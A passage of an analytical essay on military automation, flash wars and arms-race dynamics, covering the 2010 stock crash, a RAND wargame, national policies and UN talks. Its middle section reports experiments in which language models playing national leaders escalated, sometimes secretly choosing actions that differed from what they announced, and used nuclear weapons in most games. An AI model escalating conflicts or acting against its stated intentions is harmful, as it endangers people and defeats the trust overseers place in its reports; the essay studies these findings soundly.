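The danger is greater if the swarms can reach a crewed warship, or a radar that one side needs to detect a nuclear attack. Altmann and Sauer worry that swarms could attack nuclear launchers, command systems and antennas. They think this possibility would make nuclear powers more nervous, even if the attacker doubted that such a strike would work.

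They also expect swarms to make deliberate surprise attacks more tempting. Swarms may be cheap, they put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, and they can overwhelm a defender by attacking from many directions at once. A government chooses to launch a surprise attack, so it isn't a flash war. But fear of a surprise attack gives the defender a strong reason to set its own software to react quickly, which makes a flash war more likely.

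### The crash of 6 May 2010

The usual precedent for a flash war comes from the stock market. At one point on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, from its previous close. It regained much of the loss within half an hour.

US regulators later described how programs had contributed to the fall. At 2.32 p.m. an investment company began using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a broad share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This reselling raised the volume of trading, which led the investment company's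 program to sell faster. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.

Then the Chicago futures exchange's software calculated that the waiting orders would push the price too far, and it automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared, and the price then began to recover. Many individual shares went on falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Regulators have since added pauses for individual shares, and a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index now normally halts all US share trading for 15 minutes.

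A financial exchange can halt trading because every order passes through its computers. The halt stops all traders at once, so nobody loses by stopping first. Altmann and Sauer note that no authority above states can enforce a shared rule on both sides. If one swarm pauses for five seconds, the enemy's swarm keeps firing and, at a closing speed of 100 metres a second, comes 500 metres nearer. The sinking of a ship also cannot be cancelled as a trade can.

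A state can still build limits into its own weapons, for example by making a swarm withdraw after a set number of shots. This is a small disadvantage if the swarm can move out of range, but a much larger one if it is protecting a ship.

The 2010 crash is good evidence that programs can interact in ways none of their owners intended. It is a poorer guide to how often weapons would do so, partly because programs that stopped trading made the crash worse, while weapons that stop firing reduce the fighting. Many firms' programs stopped trading when prices moved strangely, which left fewer buyers and made prices fall further.

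### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, ran a wargame for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players commanded opposing forces that included autonomous systems, and they could change how much freedom those systems had. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

*Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020) describes how this happened. When a player withdrew forces to calm the crisis, the machines were likely to treat it as an opening and press the advantage. When a player moved forces forward to show determination, without hostile intent, the machines tended to treat it as an imminent attack and opened fire. Players therefore had to guess how both the enemy's machines and their own would interpret each move.

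The players also used the settings to signal resolve. A threat is easier to believe if the person making it has given up some power to call it off. But a rival can't see a drone's settings, so a player who hands over control may run the extra risk without sending a clear signal. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an enemy who kills a crew must expect a harsher response.

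RAND calls its game exploratory, and a single game can show one way a crisis could escalate but not how often crises would escalate that way. No army has fought a war with forces like these, so the result also depends on the designers' assumptions about how the machines would behave. Better software might correct the specific mistakes Hughes describes. For example, programmers could set a swarm never to pursue retreating forces, although an enemy who discovered the rule could pretend to retreat.

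### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have since replaced the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models take turns running eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated and some began arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear attacks. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

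*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. It found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest with more recent models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

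At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under time pressure. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost to both other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. Testing it only without a deadline would have given a misleading picture of how it behaves in a crisis.

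The game's rules explain part of the violence. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A leader who made concessions would usually lose ground, so it is less surprising that none did.

Payne also added random accidents to represent the confusion of war. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that the accidents, which occurred 46 times, could only make an action more severe. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but in two of them the model had chosen a less severe action and an accident raised it to the maximum.

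Jensen and colleagues tested models on a much larger scale but with single questions. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real countries as the decision-makers. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In its answers on escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time but to threaten their use 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

That figure and Payne's 95% are less inconsistent than they seem, because they count different things. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, with two decisions in each. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include it at least once. The scoring rules, the accidents and the back-and-forth between players could account for much of the remaining difference. In a real crisis, too, a small risk at each decision becomes a large one if there are enough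 decisions.

The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, shuffling only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time on just 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. They also cite Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

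Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve at length but contain little about how to accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they are ready. This explanation is plausible but unproven. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own crisis game between two nuclear-armed states and argue that nobody yet knows why the models escalate.

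### From advisers to weapons

These experiments are most relevant to level 4, where a machine would decide whether to widen a war, and to software that advises the people who decide. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but he added that models already help shape strategists' discussions.

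The software in a swarm classifies objects, chooses manoeuvres and decides when to fire. It doesn't weigh a nation's reputation, and it wasn't trained on books about nuclear strategy. A finding that Gemini threatens cities when it is losing is therefore almost no help in predicting whether an interceptor drone would mistake a turn for an attack.

Some lessons do carry over to drone swarms. Payne's scoring rewarded force, and the models used force. A swarm trained in simulation to destroy as many enemy drones as possible could likewise learn to shoot early, because the simulation doesn't penalize starting a war. The outcome also depended on which models were playing. Claude reached nuclear use against a copy of itself by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2, in a different scenario, went 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. An army that tests its swarm against a copy of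 that swarm could learn very little about how it would behave against an enemy's.

### How safe a state thinks its nuclear weapons are

Automation would be most dangerous in systems connected to nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but some states are more tempted to automate than others. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that this difference depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

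A state confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike can take time to check a warning of incoming missiles, because it could still retaliate after they land. A state that expects to lose most of its weapons or its leaders in the first strike has to decide before the missiles land. It has more to gain from software that detects an attack faster, or from a system that retaliates when the leaders no longer can. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find such automation relatively tempting.

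The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is an extreme example of this reasoning. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would give local commanders the authority to launch and send up rockets to broadcast the order. Even then, people would have to carry out the launch. Experts disagree about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

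Perimeter also complicates the idea that weaker nuclear states take more risks. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it built the system, but its leaders feared that a sudden strike on Moscow would kill them before they could order retaliation. The risks a government takes therefore depend on its confidence that it could retaliate, which can be low even in a superpower. Horowitz says there is too little evidence so far to test his argument.

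More recent choices fit it fairly well. The United States decided to put a crew in its new B-21 bomber, and the general who commanded its bomber force said in 2016, "I like the man in the loop." Russia, which regards its conventional forces as weaker than America's, has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also think that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

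A strong state can make this worse without changing its own nuclear forces. Drones and sensors that track mobile missile launchers or submarines would make a rival less confident that its nuclear weapons could survive an attack. Horowitz doubts that such systems could disarm a nuclear power. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour will have moved 10 kilometres by the time a missile arrives 15 minutes later, and the attacker would have to find and hit every launcher at almost the same moment. But a government that fears losing its weapons might still prepare to launch as soon as it receives a warning, or allow officers to launch without further orders.

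A state with secure nuclear forces thus has a selfish reason to keep its automated weapons away from a weaker rival's nuclear forces. If its swarms frighten the rival into automating nuclear retaliation, a false alarm could trigger a strike on the stronger state.

### How automation could calm a crisis

Better software could also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile from a submarine takes ten minutes to arrive and officers need five of those minutes to confirm the launch. If software cuts confirmation to one minute, the president has nine minutes to decide instead of five. Horowitz argues that this could ease the pressure to act on a false warning, and it doesn't require anyone to delegate the decision to software.

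The benefit depends on what people do with the extra time. In 1983 the Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. Altmann and Sauer note that training tapes loaded by mistake and sunlight reflected off clouds also caused Cold War alarms, and that people had time to check them. A government that trusted new software enough to remove its watch officers would lose that check. The software would also have to learn largely from simulated attacks, because there are no records of a real nuclear missile attack.

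Replacing people with machines might also weaken the pressure to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off, saying the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard.

But the same absence of people can make governments more willing to provoke each other, according to *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. The rules for incidents involving drones are also unclear. When China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, it called the drone a hazard to navigation, while the United States called the seizure unlawful. China returned the drone within days.

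Removing crews could cause more incidents but make each one less likely to bring retaliation. Whether it makes war more or less likely depends on which effect is larger. If incidents doubled but each was a third as likely to bring retaliation, total retaliation would fall by a third. If incidents tripled and the chance of retaliation only halved, total retaliation would rise by half. Nobody has good estimates of either change.

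The calming effect comes from having no one on board, not from letting the machine decide. People on the ground were operating the Global Hawk. A state can therefore get this benefit while keeping human approval, but it loses the benefit as soon as one of its machines kills someone on the other side.

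## Whether rivals really accept more risk

The argument that competition will force automation depends on some state going first, and American officials usually expect that state to be China or Russia. President Trump made this view official in June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he wrote, without giving examples, that competitors were using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

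Nobody can observe a state's risk tolerance directly. A state that delegates decisions to software may be reckless, but it may also be desperate, or its software may be good enough to make delegation fairly safe. Its written rules, spending, fielded weapons and conduct in war offer some evidence, provided the United States and its rivals are judged by the same standards.

### What American policy allows

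The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Its main safeguard is a review by three senior officials, which the deputy secretary of defense can waive in cases of "urgent military need". A major war would often create such needs, though the rules on testing and human judgment would still apply after a waiver.

The directive also requires developers to reduce the chance of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". That need not be the lowest possible level, which a weapon could reach only by never attacking anything. Any army would have to accept some risk to meet its objectives, but the department decides for itself how much is acceptable.

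Few weapons may ever have faced the review. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), and the department has disclosed little since. Developers may have avoided weapons that would need the review, or designed theirs to count as semi-autonomous or defensive. The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 clarified the procedure without adding major new limits, Breaking Defense reported.

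Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive again. It also ordered annual reviews, the first fixed schedule in the directive's history according to CSIS. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks a hurried revision posed to American troops and allies. He asked what would offset those risks if the Pentagon shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgment over the use of force. The Russian-language outlet RTVI, citing The Washington Post, reported that no new version had appeared by the end of September. None had become public by early December.

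Meanwhile Hegseth has changed the instructions around the directive. His January 2026 AI strategy called for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" and told officials to accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. In September he signed a memo on defences against drones, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should now finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using it, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo doesn't change the rules for using these defences, and mistakes against drones are less likely to kill anyone, but it does make refusing a request harder than approving one.

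The targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April goes further on paper. It describes a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. The guidance also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

Written US policy is more cautious on nuclear weapons, though less clear than it was. Trump's memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions on nuclear use. Congress had separately adopted human control of those decisions as policy in the defence law for 2025.

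Practice can also be looser than policy. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles aren't binding. Even so, American officials would surely cite similar figures from the Chinese army as proof of carelessness.

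The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 was the first to give autonomy its own section, at $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of that was for uncrewed aircraft, and about $1.2 billion, or 9%, was for software and linking different systems. The 2027 request of roughly $54 billion for the autonomous warfare group is four times the 2026 total for autonomy. It is 3.6% of a total defence request of $1.5 trillion, part of which depended on a bill that had apparently reached a dead end in Congress by December, according to Defense Daily.

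*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the planned command's mission, which is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". The quoted mission mentions industry and price, but not who approves an attack.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, Hegseth demanded that the American AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on classified military networks, drop two limits from its terms of use. The limits covered autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of reports by Reuters and Al Jazeera. Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though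 he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged both designations, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes the rulings. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation, finding that it broke the statute and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude once it was in use, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited tasks the model had allegedly refused.

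In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, but the September ruling stands until it does.

Neither court decided whether the United States may use autonomous weapons, and the dispute is weaker evidence about delegation than it first appears. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier setting the terms. Trump's June memorandum turned that objection into policy by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. Emil Michael,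 the Pentagon's chief technology official, complained to CNBC about broader limits covering battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

A government can refuse to rule out something it has no plan to do. But the refusal leaves human control dependent on the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, signed as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, depends on that policy too. It bars the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause restricts less than it seems to, and it would restrict even less if the Pentagon loosened the directive.

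### China's promises and demonstrations

China has published nothing comparable to the American directive. It says it supports a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. To meet the definition, a weapon must work without any human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, strike indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, and a drone that can be switched off falls outside the definition. Elsa Kania pointed out at the time that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day in April 2018 that Chinese diplomats announced their support for a ban.

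China has displayed impressive drone swarms, but the displays provide little evidence about whether it would let drones attack without human approval. In June 2017 a state-owned company flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together, beating an American record of 103 from the previous October. In January 2026 state television reported that one soldier could direct more than 200. For one soldier to direct that many, the drones must do most of the flying and divide up tasks among themselves. The soldier might still approve every attack, or none, and a display without an enemy doesn't show which.

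American claims about China often rest on weak evidence. At the 2019 conference where Shanahan predicted algorithm-against-algorithm fighting, Mark Esper, then defence secretary, said that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. Advertising is poor evidence of what an army does, as shown by the gap between Anduril's marketing of the Altius and its chief executive's account. More recently, two US officials told The New York Times that China was developing systems for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human intervention, according to Antena 3. They may well be right, but they were describing research, and American agencies have funded similar work for years.

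China's spending is also hard to establish. Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 contracts related to AI. They estimated that the armed forces spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, which they judged similar to American spending at the time. Secret programmes would raise the figure, and nobody has a reliable estimate for 2026. There is also almost no evidence of how China behaves in war, because it has not fought a major one since 1979.

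Chinese officers and researchers, when writing for each other, seem more cautious than Chen Hanghui's forecast of a battlefield singularity suggests. Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, read dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI in war for a 2024 study. The writers worried that the armed forces lacked good data, dependable networks and adequate ways of testing AI, and that commanders would be unable to trust or understand its output. They were writing about their own side's weaknesses, which makes the articles better evidence than statements meant for foreigners. Still, they may want money to make AI more reliable rather than a rule against using it.

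The Communist Party has another reason for caution, which is that China's armed forces belong to it, and political officers share command with military ones so that no general can act against the Party. In 2024, researchers at a Chinese military college described an AI that plays the supreme commander in computerised war games. The South China Morning Post reported that the AI was confined to the laboratory because of the rule that the Party commands the gun. A system that chose its own war aims would break that rule, which makes level 4 unattractive to Beijing. The rule would still allow a drone that hunts for tanks inside an area the Party's officers have chosen.

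### Russia's ambitions

Russian leaders have promised more than their forces have delivered. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Russian planners hoped that robots would make up 30% of the army's equipment by 2025. When the army tested the Uran-9, a small robotic tank, in Syria in 2018, operators lost contact with it after a few hundred metres in built-up areas, and its gun and sensors kept failing. In early 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, announced that a ground robot called Marker would find and destroy Western tanks in Ukraine by itself, but no convincing evidence has emerged that it did.

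Another incident suggests that Russia does not always trust a machine it cannot control. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down one of its own side's large combat drones, an S-70 Okhotnik, over Ukrainian-held territory, apparently after the operators had lost control of it. Russia may have been more concerned about Ukraine obtaining the drone's technology than about what the drone might attack, though the wreck fell where Ukrainians could collect it.

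Russia has gone further with cheaper weapons, sending some drones into combat that probably choose their own targets. People still choose nearly all targets on both sides of the war in Ukraine. US officials also told The New York Times that Lancet drones can pick targets autonomously, but footage that seemed to show a person steering one casts some doubt on that claim.

Russia's stated policy is that people must keep control of weapons and that each state should decide how. This is close to the US policy of "appropriate levels of human judgment". In September, American and Russian diplomats both pushed to remove a UN draft's requirement that people verify targets chosen by AI.

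| Evidence | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Requires human judgment, not approval of each attack | Favours a very narrow ban; no public rules for its own forces | Requires human control in a form each state chooses |
| Spending | $13.4 billion sought for autonomy in 2026, much more in 2027 | At least $1.6 billion on military AI in 2020 | Unknown |
| Systems | Automatic ship and missile defences; some drones that could work at level 2 | Automatic ship defences; swarms in demonstrations | Automatic ship defences; a few drones probably at level 2 |
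| Conduct in war | AI proposed targets in Iran, people validated them | No major war since 1979 | People choose nearly all targets, with some exceptions |

Of the three countries, Russia has gone furthest in combat, which gives some support to the American view. But it is also the only one fighting an enemy that jams its drones every day. Ukraine, under the same pressure, reportedly sent autonomous drones to the front first, despite its own rules. Circumstances explain both countries' behaviour at least as well as a greater Russian willingness to take risks does. The evidence supports no firm conclusion about how China would behave.

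### Do authoritarian rulers trust machines more than soldiers?

Work's hypothesis that authoritarian governments would prefer total automation has some basis in fact. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years about the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Since 2023 Xi Jinping has removed two defence ministers and several of the country's most senior generals. A ruler who trusts his officers so little might well like the idea of a weapon that cannot mutiny or panic.

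The opposing claim is that such rulers keep decisions to themselves and would resist delegating them to anyone, including a machine. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge showed in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that some governments that feared a coup promoted officers for loyalty, discouraged realistic training and made units wait for orders from the capital, even when this lost them battles.

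These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because delegating to a captain is different from delegating to software. A captain can refuse an order or join a plot. A defence minister who loads one list of targets onto ten thousand drones takes decisions away from many captains, so a level 2 weapon may look to the minister like centralised control. The minister loses control at level 3, where he or she can't predict what the drones will do once the enemy's machines respond, and at level 4, where software would make the decisions that rulers are least willing to give up.

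So an authoritarian government might be readier than a democracy to use level 2 weapons, but no readier to let machines run a battle or a war. Even the claim about level 2 is uncertain, because democracies have their own motive to use such weapons, which is that voters dislike casualties. Many of the best-known steps towards delegation came from democracies, including Israel's Harpy, America's Phalanx and Patriot, and Ukraine's trial in 2024. But the Soviet Union built comparable naval guns, as well as the far more alarming Perimeter, and democracies publish more, so their weapons are easier to find and count.

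Talmadge's cases suggest that a government's type is a poor guide to how much it will delegate. North Vietnam, a communist dictatorship, let its field commanders use their initiative, while South Vietnam's government controlled its officers tightly because it feared them. Saddam Hussein also controlled his officers tightly out of fear, until defeats by Iran in 1986 frightened him into loosening control of some units, which then fought much better. How a government thinks the war is going may therefore be a better guide to what it will delegate than its type is.

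### How two cautious states can frighten each other

In the earlier worked example, a cautious state that believed its rival had delegated would delegate too, even if the belief was false. Now suppose the state isn't sure. Holding back scores −25 if the rival has delegated and 0 if it hasn't, while delegating scores −15 if the rival has delegated and −5 if it hasn't. If the state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the rival has delegated, both choices have an expected score of about −8.3. If it thinks the chance is higher, delegating is better. A cautious government can therefore have reason to delegate even if it thinks its rival probably isn't reckless.

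Ambiguous evidence can easily push a government over that threshold. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has delegated, and then sees the rival demonstrate a large swarm. Every rival that had delegated would stage such a display, but so would 40% of cautious rivals, for publicity or to deter an attack. Out of 100 possible rivals, the display would come from all 20 that have delegated and 32 of the 80 cautious ones. The chance that this rival has delegated is now 20 in 52, or 38%, which is above the threshold, so the government delegates. If the rival was in fact cautious, it notices the preparations, makes the same calculation and delegates too, so both governments' suspicions come true.

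Both Washington and Beijing have plenty of such evidence. An American analyst can cite the swarms, Chen's article, China's definition of autonomous weapons, which excludes nearly everything, and the uncrewed aircraft China displayed at a parade in September 2025. A Chinese analyst can cite the $54 billion request, American targeting guidance that foresees "completely autonomous systems", and the US government's blacklisting of a company that refused to lift its limits. Many of the Chinese authors Bresnick studied already believed that the United States was ahead. This evidence is genuine, but none of it shows an American or Chinese drone choosing a target in battle.

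Governments have made this kind of mistake before. In the late 1950s American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, with the help of satellite photographs. Even after this correction, the United States went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. The mistaken forecast had helped to justify the build-up, though other pressures also contributed.

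Suspicion of a rival can still be reasonable, because a government that wrongly assumed its rival was cautious could lose ships or territory. But planning for the worst case makes it more likely. In the model, Trump's claim that competitors have little regard for oversight does harm even if it is partly true, because any exaggeration raises the perceived chance of delegation and so weakens the case for holding back.

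### Whether "arms race" is the right term

The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, published in April 2026, describes states stockpiling technology in case they have to fight "drone against drone and algorithm against algorithm". Defence and intelligence officials, who supplied much of the account, said that Chinese, American and Russian agents were watching each other's production lines, military displays and arms deals. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which sells AI weapons, said that the three countries were building such weapons as a deterrent, and compared the result to mutually assured destruction. According to Antena 3, the newspaper found that it was unclear which country was ahead, many programmes were still in research and development, and budgets were secret.

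Scharre had rejected the term "arms race" in a 2021 article. In an arms race, as usually defined, rivals build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other. Britain and Germany had one before 1914, when each took the other's battleships into account in planning its own. He argued that military AI did not fit the definition because spending was small and AI is a general technology, more like electricity than a battleship. In October 2025, when AI was about 1% of the US defence budget, he told 80,000 Hours that he still saw a contest over learning to use the technology.

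Since then the spending has started to look more like a race, at least in the United States. The request for one organisation rose from $225 million to about $54 billion in a single year, which is unusually fast. But most of that money would go to hardware, so AI's share of the budget could still be close to Scharre's figure. The Army also plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and equipment for breaching obstacles by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

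It is less clear whether rivals are responding to each other. Hegseth justified his new command by the pace of war and the spread of cheap precision weapons, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Much of that lesson comes from Ukraine, so the command is more a case of adopting what works in someone else's war than of reacting to a rival. An earlier American programme, Replicator, was aimed at China, however. In 2023 the Pentagon set out to field thousands of cheap drones within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. The obstacles were mostly production, software and procurement, as Scharre's view would predict.

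The term "arms race" therefore describes drone purchases better than it did in 2025, but it still poorly describes decisions about how much to delegate to machines. No one has shown that the United States or China gave a weapon more autonomy because the other had done so. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees a barely controlled AI race between the two superpowers, but he is writing about AI in general, where they clearly compete over chips and models.

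The choice of word matters because a government that thinks it is in a race treats time spent on testing as time lost. Scharre's main worry in 2021 was that states would field unsafe systems for that reason. Hegseth's instruction to count delay as a risk follows the same logic. If states are instead competing to learn how to use the technology, time spent finding out that a system fails helps them compete.

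## Whether limits could survive a major war

A government that distrusts its rival has less reason to delegate to algorithms first if both have accepted a limit and each can see the other keeping it. CCW members have sought such a limit on autonomous weapons since 2014, when they held the first of three informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They now have a shared definition and some principles, but no new binding rule.

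### What states agreed in November 2026

After a week of talks in Geneva, the 128 members gave a group of government experts until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times. The decision was made on 21 November 2026. The experts will also recommend whether the accord should be legally binding, so the process could end in a treaty, a set of guidelines or nothing.

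The experts' task has grown slowly. In 2021 the members told them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and in 2023 asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The experts now have to produce the instrument itself. But the conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate avoids it.

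In October, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and that China was among nine that abstained. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama later proposed opening negotiations and wanted to finish a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Guardian report.

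Russia did the most to slow the conference. On the first day it blocked the agenda by objecting to observers, which pushed much of the week's work behind closed doors. A draft from the last night would have opened negotiations on a protocol that mostly set out how existing law applies to these weapons, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. A diplomat told the agency that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. But Brazil's ambassador said "nobody's innocent", suggesting that other countries were sheltering behind Russia.

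The United States asked for five years instead of two. Like Russia and Israel, it rejects binding rules in principle, according to a German report in Head Topics, *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. Delegates from the three countries gave some of their reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate argued that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, because existing law already applies and autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The American delegate said experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies. Israel's delegate gave little reason beyond insisting that the experts' work should not prejudge the form of any agreement.

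Support for a treaty among strong military powers is weaker than the 163 votes suggest. RBC-Ukraine lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, and Germany says it would join talks on a binding protocol if one could win consensus, but neither insisted on negotiations.

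The majority could write a treaty in another forum, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Singapore's delegate warned in September that a binding agreement without the states most able to build autonomous weapons would hardly be effective. Such an agreement might still shame the states that stayed out, but it could not reassure the United States about China.

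### The clauses that disappeared

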